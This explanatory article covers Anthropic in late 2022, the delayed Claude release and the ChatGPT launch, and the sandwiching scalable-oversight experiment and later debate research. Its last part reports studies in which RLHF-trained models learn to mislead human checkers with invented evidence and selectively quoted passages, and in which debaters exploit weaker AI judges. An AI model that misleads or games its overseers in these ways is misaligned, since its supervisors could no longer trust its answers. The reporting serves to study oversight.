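# Anthropic in November 2022: the sandwiching experiment and the FTX collapse

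## What was Anthropic in November 2022, just before ChatGPT?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops the Claude family of language models and listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. In November 2022, it was a research company less than two years old, with well under a hundred people and nothing the public could use.

In November 2022, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people without expert knowledge can get reliable answers out of an unreliable model. The same month, its largest investor, the crypto exchange FTX, went bankrupt. On November 30, OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left, released ChatGPT. Anthropic had already had its own chatbot for months but had not released it to the public.

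### The founders and their money

Dario Amodei resigned as OpenAI's vice president for research in late 2020. Six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela, left with him, and seven more OpenAI staff joined Anthropic soon after its founding in early 2021, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei had led the work on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. The newsletter Big Technology (2025) reports that the project used 50 to 60% of OpenAI's computing power. But Amodei did not decide when OpenAI released its models, how it deployed them, or whom it hired, and his group fell out with the leadership over these matters. Jack Clark, another founder, recalled that the group spent half its time trying to convince other people.

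Amodei gave his own reasons in a February 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026). He and his co-founders believed that models would keep improving as developers gave them more data and computing power, a view OpenAI was coming to accept. They also believed that such models would have enormous economic and safety consequences, and he was not convinced that OpenAI was serious about handling them well. One person who spoke with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei also distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Some people inside OpenAI saw Amodei's concern with safety as a way to gain control of the company.

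The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits for its investors but whose board may weigh those profits against a stated public purpose. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the purpose from the 2021 certificate of incorporation: to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. The company's legal name is Anthropic, PBC, and it is incorporated in Delaware, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of the listing. It is uncertain how much the form binds anybody. Perrigo notes that it is unclear whether the public could sue board members who neglected the purpose.

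In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In April 2022, it raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX. The two rounds totaled $704 million, of which FTX reportedly supplied $500 million.

Anthropic probably had between 50 and 85 employees in November 2022. The company gave its size as around 40 people in the April announcement, and Perrigo puts it at roughly 50 that summer. The Information reported 85 employees at the start of a year in which the staff grew to 300. That year must be 2023, since Pasricha (2025), in *Anthropic*, gives roughly 300 for December 2023. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023.

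### Language models, and why they are hard to supervise

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a vast amount of text by adjusting the numbers inside it, called parameters, until it gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. In his 2026 New Yorker profile *What Is Claude?*, Lewis-Kraus calls the result "a monumental pile of small numbers."

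After this training, the model will continue any text. Lewis-Kraus points out, in passages of the same profile that *What Is Claude?* (skybrian, 2026) quotes, that it will complete a recipe for sarin gas as readily as a line of Dr. Seuss. To get a useful assistant, developers have to push it towards one kind of continuation. Anthropic's researchers began with sample dialogues between a human and a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and had the model continue the assistant's part. In one, the human asks whether it really matters to put salt in the spaghetti water.

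A more lasting method is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is fine-tuning towards the answers people prefer. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by two points, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model produces answers, the second model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

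The weak point is in the first step. The scores reflect what people approved of, which matches what is correct only as long as people can tell the difference. Someone who knows no chemistry, comparing two confident answers about a reaction, may well pick the better-written one. Over many thousands of such comparisons, the training rewards answers for being convincing. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) compares the difficulty to that of a chess novice, who can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves even though a grandmaster easily spots the novice's. Researchers call the problem scalable oversight, meaning how to supervise AI systems reliably even when they know more or can do more than their supervisors. Anthropic's experiment of November 2022 was an attempt to study it with the models available at the time.

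It was one of several lines of research. By April 2022 the company's researchers had worked out in mathematical detail some of what happens inside small language models, and had begun studying large ones. They had used RLHF to make models more "helpful and harmless", and had released a dataset so that other laboratories could do the same. They had also studied the sudden jumps in ability that appear as models grow.

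All this required Anthropic to have its own large models. Anthropic justified its existence by arguing that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so somebody careful had to build them. But it admitted that building them might speed up what the founders were worried about. It called this a trade-off and described managing it as a balancing act.

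### How good were its models?

On 17 November, a group at Stanford University released *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a comparison of 30 language models from 12 organisations (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022). The group gave the models 16 core tests, which included answering questions, summarising news articles and detecting toxic comments. Each model got the same instructions and usually the same five worked examples. Anthropic's entry was Anthropic-LM v4-s3, a model with 52 billion parameters. It was closed to the public, but the company gave the group access for the study.

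Anthropic's model was in the top three for accuracy, for robustness (accuracy when, for instance, the questions contain typing errors) and for fairness (accuracy when, for instance, the dialect changes). OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three. A Microsoft and NVIDIA model with 530 billion parameters, ten times as many as Anthropic's, was second for accuracy and fairness, so Anthropic's must have been third on both.

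Liang and colleagues attributed this to training. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, the OpenAI and Anthropic models were the only ones in the study that had been instruction-tuned, which *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022) explains as fine-tuning with human feedback. That is suggestive, but two models are a small sample, and neither company had published how it did the tuning.

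On individual tests the gaps were sometimes wide. These are the percentages of correct answers that Liang and colleagues report, with a stronger model alongside:

| Test | Anthropic-LM | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 36.2 | 62.0 (text-davinci-002) |
| NaturalQuestions, without reference text | 28.7 | 38.5 (Microsoft/NVIDIA, 530 billion) |
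| WikiFact (recall of facts) | 22.3 | 34.3 (Microsoft/NVIDIA, 530 billion) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 16 or less | 35.0 (text-davinci-002) |
| BBQ (questions that touch on social stereotypes) | 40 or less | 89.5 (text-davinci-002) |

The 36.2 on TruthfulQA was low, but it was still the second-best result of all 30 models. Google's strongest models are missing from the ranking because the Stanford group could not get access to them. The scores also depended heavily on how the questions were formatted. On one multiple-choice test, a model from Meta fell from 79.1% to 30.2% when the researchers changed the format. Third place out of 30 is therefore a rough measure. Still, a company of this size had a model in the same class as those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

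Liang and colleagues do not call this model Claude, and there is no good ground for assuming that it was.

### The first Claude

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it trained the first version of Claude "in the spring of 2022". Perrigo writes that the company had just finished training it in the summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Reuters dated the training to early 2022 in a June 2026 report carried by Inside Retail. These dates may be consistent, since a chatbot goes through several rounds of training and there is no fixed rule for which one counts as the end. In any case, the model existed well before November, and Anthropic was using it for research and internal safety testing.

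In the 2023 essay, Anthropic explained that it had "decided to prioritize using [Claude] for safety research rather than public deployments". In the same passage, it wrote that it did not wish to advance the pace of AI capabilities and was careful even about demonstrating them. Anthropic added that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public already had was now smaller.

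Amodei gave a more dramatic account in February 2026, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. He said that Anthropic waited to release a chatbot until somebody else had, because the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI.

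The two versions are compatible, since the essay also warns of competitive races in general. But the 2023 version presents the delay as a choice about priorities, while in 2026 Amodei calls it a sacrifice and uses it as evidence of his company's sincerity. Between the two, in 2024, he was less sure about the decision. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

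Both explanations are Anthropic's own, given after ChatGPT had shown what a chatbot could be worth. Some earlier evidence supports the research motive. In the May 2021 funding announcement, Amodei said that he expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". The evidence for the fear of a race is what he said later. Claude's behavior may also have been a reason to delay its release, whatever Anthropic thought about arms races. In the passages that skybrian copied, Claude had "off days", and users could tip it into an aggressive manner that Amodei called "dragon mode".

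### The rumour and the launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI also had chatbot projects under way. According to a Reuters report in Inside Retail, which cites four people familiar with the matter, some employees were working on a "super-assistant" while co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. At one point, OpenAI's managers considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, their next large model.

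In mid-November 2022, people at OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to build one quickly. One person there recalled how abruptly the deadline came: "we got to ship this in two weeks." ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The journalist Karen Hao gives much the same account in *Empire of AI* (2025), her book on OpenAI.

This is hard to reconcile with the best-known argument in Anthropic's favour. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, made it with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper about costly signals. These are actions that show good faith because anyone insincere would lose by taking them. Toner and her co-authors argued that Anthropic had held Claude back until a competitor released something comparable, and had thereby shown that it would accept a loss to avoid a rush. Perrigo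 reports that many people concerned with AI safety saw the delay the same way.

Delaying Claude was a sacrifice for safety only if Claude was good enough to release and a company of fifty people could have turned it into a successful product. That is plausible, given how ChatGPT fared, but nobody can check it now. Safety would also have to be the reason for the delay, rather than dragon mode or a preference for research.

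A signal also needs someone to receive it, which seems the harder condition to meet. Anthropic explained its reasoning publicly in March 2023. In November 2022, the people it would have been most useful to reassure were at OpenAI, and they heard that a rival had a chatbot. Either they did not know that Anthropic meant to hold it back, or they did not count on Anthropic continuing to do so. The delay did nothing to calm the competition at the time, though Toner and her co-authors could read it a year later as evidence about Anthropic's character.

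The other reading is that Claude set off the race without ever being released. Before the Reuters report, a LessWrong commenter, in the discussion under *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, gave only about a 30% chance that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. The Reuters report makes the general idea a good deal more likely, though it mentions rumours and no demonstration. This reading depends on the four sources correctly remembering, more than three years later, what moved Altman. It also depends on the March date being a real plan that OpenAI would have kept to if it had heard no rumours. Reuters says only that managers considered that date, and because OpenAI already had the parts, some other scare might have had the same effect.

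Amodei's "few months" can still be right, depending on the comparison. Compared with releasing Claude as soon as it was ready, waiting delayed the race by about three months on Perrigo's dating, or by six or more if Claude was ready in the spring. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March, in which case Anthropic's work brought the race forward by three or four months. Another LessWrong commenter replied that it can be true both that OpenAI felt pressed by Anthropic and that Anthropic showed restraint. On the present evidence, that is the most likely answer. Anthropic would then deserve credit for how it handled Claude, but it would remain an open question whether a company that wanted to avoid a race should have been building frontier chatbots at all.

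## How did the sandwiching experiment work, and what did it find?

The experiment took its design from Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) observed that GPT-3 seemed to have learned enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But that advice was hard to get, because GPT-3 tended to continue a medical question the way a random internet user would. Cotra asked how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell whether they had succeeded.

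In medicine, doctors can judge whether a model's answers are right. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between people who are worse than it at a task and people who are better, then look for ways to help the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. In one of her examples, expert software engineers would first train a model to solve small coding puzzles, and people who cannot code would then try to train it equally well by some other process.

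The experts must not help the weaker group. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that training should use no data from the experts. Another comment expressed pessimism about the idea because business owners and their lawyers have had the same problem for centuries. The owner knows what the contract should achieve and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who knew both would usually get a much better contract.

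### From the proposal to an experiment

On 4 November 2022, Anthropic published *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which turned sandwiching, an idea nobody had yet tried, into a research protocol. The non-expert participants understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill they need to do it reliably. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it when simply asked. The experts also have the knowledge, but they take part only at the end, to check how well the participants did.

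The work has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the participants try to improve the model until they are convinced it performs well, and the experts then compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can judge whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a method that works the first time without experts to catch mistakes, since nobody will have the expertise to check a model that outperforms everyone.

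Bowman and colleagues simplified sandwiching in two ways for their experiment. Participants could only chat with a fixed model, and an answer key took the place of the experts. Cotra, by contrast, wanted people to train the model further and to work on "fuzzy" tasks, for which nobody can write down a simple scoring rule. The experiment's multiple-choice questions are far from fuzzy, since an answer key can score them. Bowman and colleagues argue that the fixed model is a minor limitation, because if people can reliably get good answers through chat, developers can later use those answers as training material.

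### The two tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test with nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four choices, so pure guessing scores 25%.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test based on long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. Each passage is about 5,000 words long and takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Educated readers do well on the questions when they have enough time, so Bowman and colleagues made their participants non-experts by limiting them to five minutes. A commenter on Cotra's post had suggested this method the year before.

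The published expert scores for both tests should be interpreted with caution. For QuALITY, the "experts" were ordinary online workers without a time limit. Three of them answered each of 367 questions, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated a score of 89.8% without having a panel of experts take the test. They used the scores of people at the 95th percentile of the original exams and made "an educated guess" where they had no such scores. Bowman and colleagues round the result to 90%.

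Hendrycks and colleagues also gave MMLU to ordinary online workers, who got 34.5% right. Bowman and colleagues seem to have missed this, since they write that, as far as they understood, they were the first to test people on MMLU questions. Their own participants scored 57% without help, so non-experts' scores evidently vary widely.

### What the participants did

Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten people, five for each test. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful but not to be harmless.

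Participants saw the question next to a chat window. On QuALITY the model was given the passage from the start, but on both tests participants had to ask it the question themselves. They then chose an answer and one of five confidence levels, from 25% to 100%. A reset button cleared the conversation from the model's input but left it visible to the participant. This was useful because the model tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake could affect the rest of the conversation.

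After each answer, participants saw the correct one. Bowman and colleagues wanted them to learn which ways of questioning the model worked, but this broke the rule that participants must work without the experts' knowledge. Participants probably learned little about the subjects this way, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The more serious problem is that they never had to judge, without an answer key, whether a method had become reliable enough to use, as a real supervisor would.

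### How accurate were they?

Besides scoring people individually, Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four participants in a vote weighted by confidence. If someone chooses B with 60% confidence, the calculation splits the other 40% evenly among A, C and D, or about 13% each. It then multiplies the four people's probabilities for each choice, and the choice with the largest product wins. An answer given with 25% confidence has no influence because it is the same as guessing, while one given with 100% confidence, which counts as 99%, has a lot. If three people choose B at 60% and the fourth chooses C at 100%, the product for B is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.0033, or about 0.0007. The product for C is 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.133 × 0.99, or about 0.0023, so C wins even though three of the four people chose B.

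These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model with the best automatic prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published expert estimate | 90.0 | 93.5 |

In the best automatic prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, the scoring model from RLHF picked the best version, and the model used that version to answer. A person chatting with the model still scored about 10 points higher on both tests.

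With the model's help, the average participant closed 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. Comparing the assisted vote with the unaided vote gives 50% and 83%. Bowman and colleagues do not report these percentages, which come from simple arithmetic on their figures. The MMLU percentages are only as reliable as the expert estimate, which involves guesswork.

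A hundred questions is also a small sample. The standard error of a score of 78% on 100 questions is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 100), or about 4 points, so the true figure could easily be 8 points higher or lower. For the difference between an assisted and an unaided vote, the margin is about 12 points. The 36-point gain from the model in the QuALITY vote is far larger than that margin, but the 12-point gain in the MMLU vote only about equals it. The 10-point lead over automatic prompting is barely larger than its own margin of about 9 points. These margins, too, are rough calculations that are not in the paper, and they don't account for how much another four people might have differed from these four.

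The table leaves out two of the ten participants. One scored 84% on MMLU without the model and another scored 89% on QuALITY, both above the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating but thought these two were just unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. They had a reason to drop them, since the experiment was meant to test people who do worse than the model on their own. But dropping them lowers the unaided average and removes the people the model probably helped least. The main result would hold with them included. Even if the model had not helped them at all, the average gain across all five participants on each task would have been about 15 points on MMLU instead of 18, and about 23 on QuALITY instead of 28.

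The source of the gain is harder to establish. Bowman and colleagues call a model misaligned on a task if it performs poorly when simply asked but would perform well after a modest intervention, such as some fine-tuning. They treat the participants' success as some evidence that the model knew more than it showed. On MMLU, there is a simpler possible explanation. A person and the model each scored 57% alone. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on about 82% of the questions, and a person who chose sensibly between the two answers could reach 75% without drawing out any hidden knowledge. Bowman and colleagues concede that their automatic prompts are a weak test of misalignment.

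### Tactics that helped

Participants answering MMLU questions learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions and single facts before showing the model the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer would not bias them. They also turned each answer choice into a separate true-or-false question, resetting after each one, and looked for inconsistencies. One participant noticed that this left the model less room for "inventing plausible context to sell the answer".

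In one of the randomly chosen conversations in the paper, the participant had to classify a provision in a farmland deed that required any later lots to be at least two acres and carry only single-family homes. The model first answered "restrictive covenant", which was not among the choices. After a reset, the participant asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative one, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and which of them would fit a limit on lot size. The model answered that a negative covenant would. The participant reset again, pasted in the full question with all four choices, got the same answer and chose it, which was correct.

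On QuALITY, the best tactic was to ask the model for a quotation and then search the passage to check that it was real. Even a paraphrase usually contained an unusual term, such as "radium gun", that a participant could search for. The model did worse on questions of interpretation, such as the message of a story, where it tended to make things up. It could also answer plain factual questions badly. When one participant asked whether the hero of a space adventure ever gets mugged, the model said yes, he eventually gets his revenge on a pirate. The participant still chose the right answer.

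With only five minutes on QuALITY, participants hardly ever used the reset button, and their conversations averaged 6 turns, compared with 11 on MMLU. But they had the passage to check the model against, while on MMLU they had little except the model's other answers.

### The leadership question

Bowman and colleagues include a conversation in which this went wrong. The question was which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologists Kurt Lewin, Ronald Lippitt and Ralph White. The choices were laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, and a mix of laissez-faire and democratic.

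The participant first asked about the experiment in general, and the model described preschool children playing with blocks. In a new conversation, the participant asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The model answered that it had not, and that the group with a democratic leader had been the most productive. In a third conversation, the participant asked the same about authoritarian leadership, and the model said that this was also false and that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

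The answer key is right, at least about the quantity of work. *Chapter 10* of an online textbook on group communication reports that the boys worked 74% of the time under authoritarian leaders, 50% under democratic ones and 33% under laissez-faire ones. When the leader left the room, the authoritarian groups dropped to 29%, while the democratic groups fell only to 46%. Observers also thought the democratic groups' work was better and more original. *Leadership Styles*, a short summary of White and Lippitt's 1960 book, also reports more work under autocracy but stronger motivation under democracy. The boys were not preschoolers, since Billig, in *Kurt Lewin’s leadership studies and his legacy to social psychology*, describes eleven-year-olds who met after school to make masks.

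The participant had followed good practice by asking separate true-or-false questions and starting a fresh conversation for each. The participant could have noticed that the model ranked laissez-faire leadership last in one conversation and authoritarian leadership last in the next. But the model favored democratic leadership every time, and resets only expose mistakes that vary between conversations. The model may have learned this mistake from its training text, since Lewin concluded that democratic leadership was best, and many later texts repeat his conclusion without the figures on output.

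Voting also does little to correct mistakes of this kind. Without the model, voting raised accuracy on MMLU by 9 points over the average person. With the model, it added less than 3 points, probably in part because all four people were consulting the same source and sharing its errors. On QuALITY, where they could check the passage, voting added 9 points to the assisted score.

### Confidence

A supervisor needs to know which answers to rely on, so Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident people were in their answers and how often they were right. They grouped the answers by the five confidence levels and compared each level with the share of its answers that were correct. If people were right 39% of the time when they reported 42% confidence, the error at that level was 3 points. The calibration error is the unweighted average of the errors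 at the five levels.

The model's help reduced the average participant's calibration error from 17 to 7 on QuALITY but increased it from 6 to 12 on MMLU. Average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so participants went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

The problem is clearer in the combined votes. With the model's help, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions, and 88% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on MMLU and about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY were made at maximum confidence, so someone who acted only on those answers would still have made most of the mistakes.

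### What Bowman and colleagues claimed

The researchers claimed that people using an unreliable model through chat "substantially outperform" both the model and their own unaided efforts on these two tests. They concluded that scalable oversight could usefully be studied with existing models and tests. The evidence supports this, though more firmly for QuALITY than for MMLU, where four unaided people voting together matched the model's best score.

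Bowman and colleagues explicitly did not claim that chatting with a model is a satisfactory way to oversee more capable ones, and they ruled it out for high-stakes use because of the model's confident errors. They also cautioned that direct questions may miss much of what the model knows. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so training had partly prepared the model for this task, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike anything in the training. Anthropic had also trained this model to be helpful. It misled people by being wrong, and the experiment did not test what happens when a model tries to deceive them. Bowman and colleagues called for trials of more elaborate methods, such as debate between models. In their next experiment, they planned to let participants practice on a different task, so that nobody would need to see the answers.

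## Has later research borne the result out?

Bowman and colleagues showed that people could get better answers by questioning an unreliable model than they or the model could alone. Later work suggests that this result depended on conditions that mostly no longer hold, most importantly that the participants knew things the model did not. Debate has done better in experiments than a single model arguing its case, though the most recent gains are modest.

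### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The method should favor the truth if telling a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assigned. That answer is wrong half the time, and the judge can only ask questions.

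The earliest tests, which predate the sandwiching experiment, found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right answer and for a wrong answer to QuALITY questions, with quotations from the passage. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each passage. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), most of the same researchers added a round of counter-arguments and allowed 16 judges five minutes. The judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% after reading both rounds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

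In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed the setup so that judges could not read the story at all. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

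In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In nearly half of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, which a better debater might not do. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of people, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and seldom answered its opponent. Its arguments for wrong answers were also so unconvincing that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

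Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, improved GPT-4 Turbo's debates by having it write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. Human judges answered correctly 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with a consultant and 88% with two debaters. In a separate comparison with AI judges, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did. This is the most hopeful finding for debate, since models will presumably keep getting more persuasive.

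The rise from 60% to 88% overstates what arguing contributes, because the unaided judges saw none of the story, and quotations from it help even without arguments. The 10-point lead over consultancy is a fairer measure, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In their tests with AI judges, debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

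Kenton and colleagues also tried "open consultancy", in which the model picks its own answer, and they consider the 2022 chat a version of this. The judges were as convinced by the model's wrong answers as by its right ones. When an opponent argued back, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

These results disagree less than they seem to. In the two 2022 studies, the judges could read the passage, so the arguments added little. In 2023 and 2024, human judges saw only what the debaters quoted from the story, so it helped a lot to have an opponent who could supply a missing quotation. GPT-4 failed in 2023 largely because it debated poorly, and selecting the best of 16 arguments seems to have fixed that.

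Two newer studies are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) made the closest comparison with plain chat. In it, 192 people freely questioned GPT-4 about problems on which it was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who searched online to check GPT-4's answers became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

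In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested human judges with Claude Opus 4.5 and no hidden text. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical matters, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. By design, about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

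Those percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people. If those were the group sizes, the 9-point difference between the two final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the evidence that debate helped the judges is stronger than the evidence that it beats consultancy. A score of 57.6% is also low for a question with two choices. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate can correct people's mistakes, but with a strong current model and no text to quote from, people are still wrong about a third of the time or more.

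### Training that rewards persuasion

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether RLHF could make a model better at defending wrong answers without anyone intending it. The team included Bowman and Ethan Perez, who had both worked on the 2022 experiment. The researchers trained a small Meta model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. A second model, which predicted human judgments, supplied the reward. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right.

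Training hardly changed the model's accuracy, but readers accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%. With a reward based on general chat preferences, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming version, students who had ten minutes to test each program accepted 47.9% of the faulty ones, up from 29.6%.

Before the training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were consistent and included invented evidence that looked authoritative. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. That is a problem for the best QuALITY tactic of 2022, asking for a quotation and looking it up.

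The cause of the change is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories to a few hundred tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so training could reward only how an argument sounded. When they restored the stories and switched to a newer Llama model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the part with human readers.

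Wen and colleagues replied that they limited information by design, because real graders do not have time to check everything. That is a fair description of graders, but it does not explain why the model being trained should also lack the story, which usually left it no way of knowing the answer. The readers were fooled more often, so the study shows that people are vulnerable to a model trained in this way. It is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

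Some researchers now train models through debate, so that an opponent can expose a bad argument before it earns a reward. In their survey, Carro and colleagues credit a 2026 study with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (gaming the reward) compared with a standard method using AI feedback. In another 2026 study they cite, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

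People may not notice that a model is misleading them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability and then discuss five of them with a model. Depending on the group, the model had instructions to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the introductory conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the model that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that was always wrong 48%.

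The 2022 participants did get such feedback. The experiment by Jones and colleagues, published in November 2026, suggests that the participants might not have judged the model's reliability as well without it.

### When the model outscores the experts

Sandwiching requires a model that is worse than the experts who check the outcome. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, built a test that suited this well. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they could search the web and typically spent more than half an hour on a question. GPT-4 scored 39%, between the two groups. The expert score came from testing actual experts, unlike the estimate for MMLU.

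The gap closed within a year. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored about 77% on a difficult subset of GPQA, against 70% for specialists the company had recruited. o1 also scored about 92% on MMLU, above the 90% that Bowman and colleagues had used as the expert level. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached about 92% on the GPQA subset. Sandwiching requires a model that scores between non-experts and experts, and the leading models no longer do so on these two tests.

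An answer key can still show whether such a model is right, but the participants have less to contribute. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and found that people answering MMLU questions were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. People probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, which could also explain the pattern. Still, it fits the idea that two equally good guessers who make different mistakes can do better together than alone, an advantage that shrinks as the model learns what the people know.

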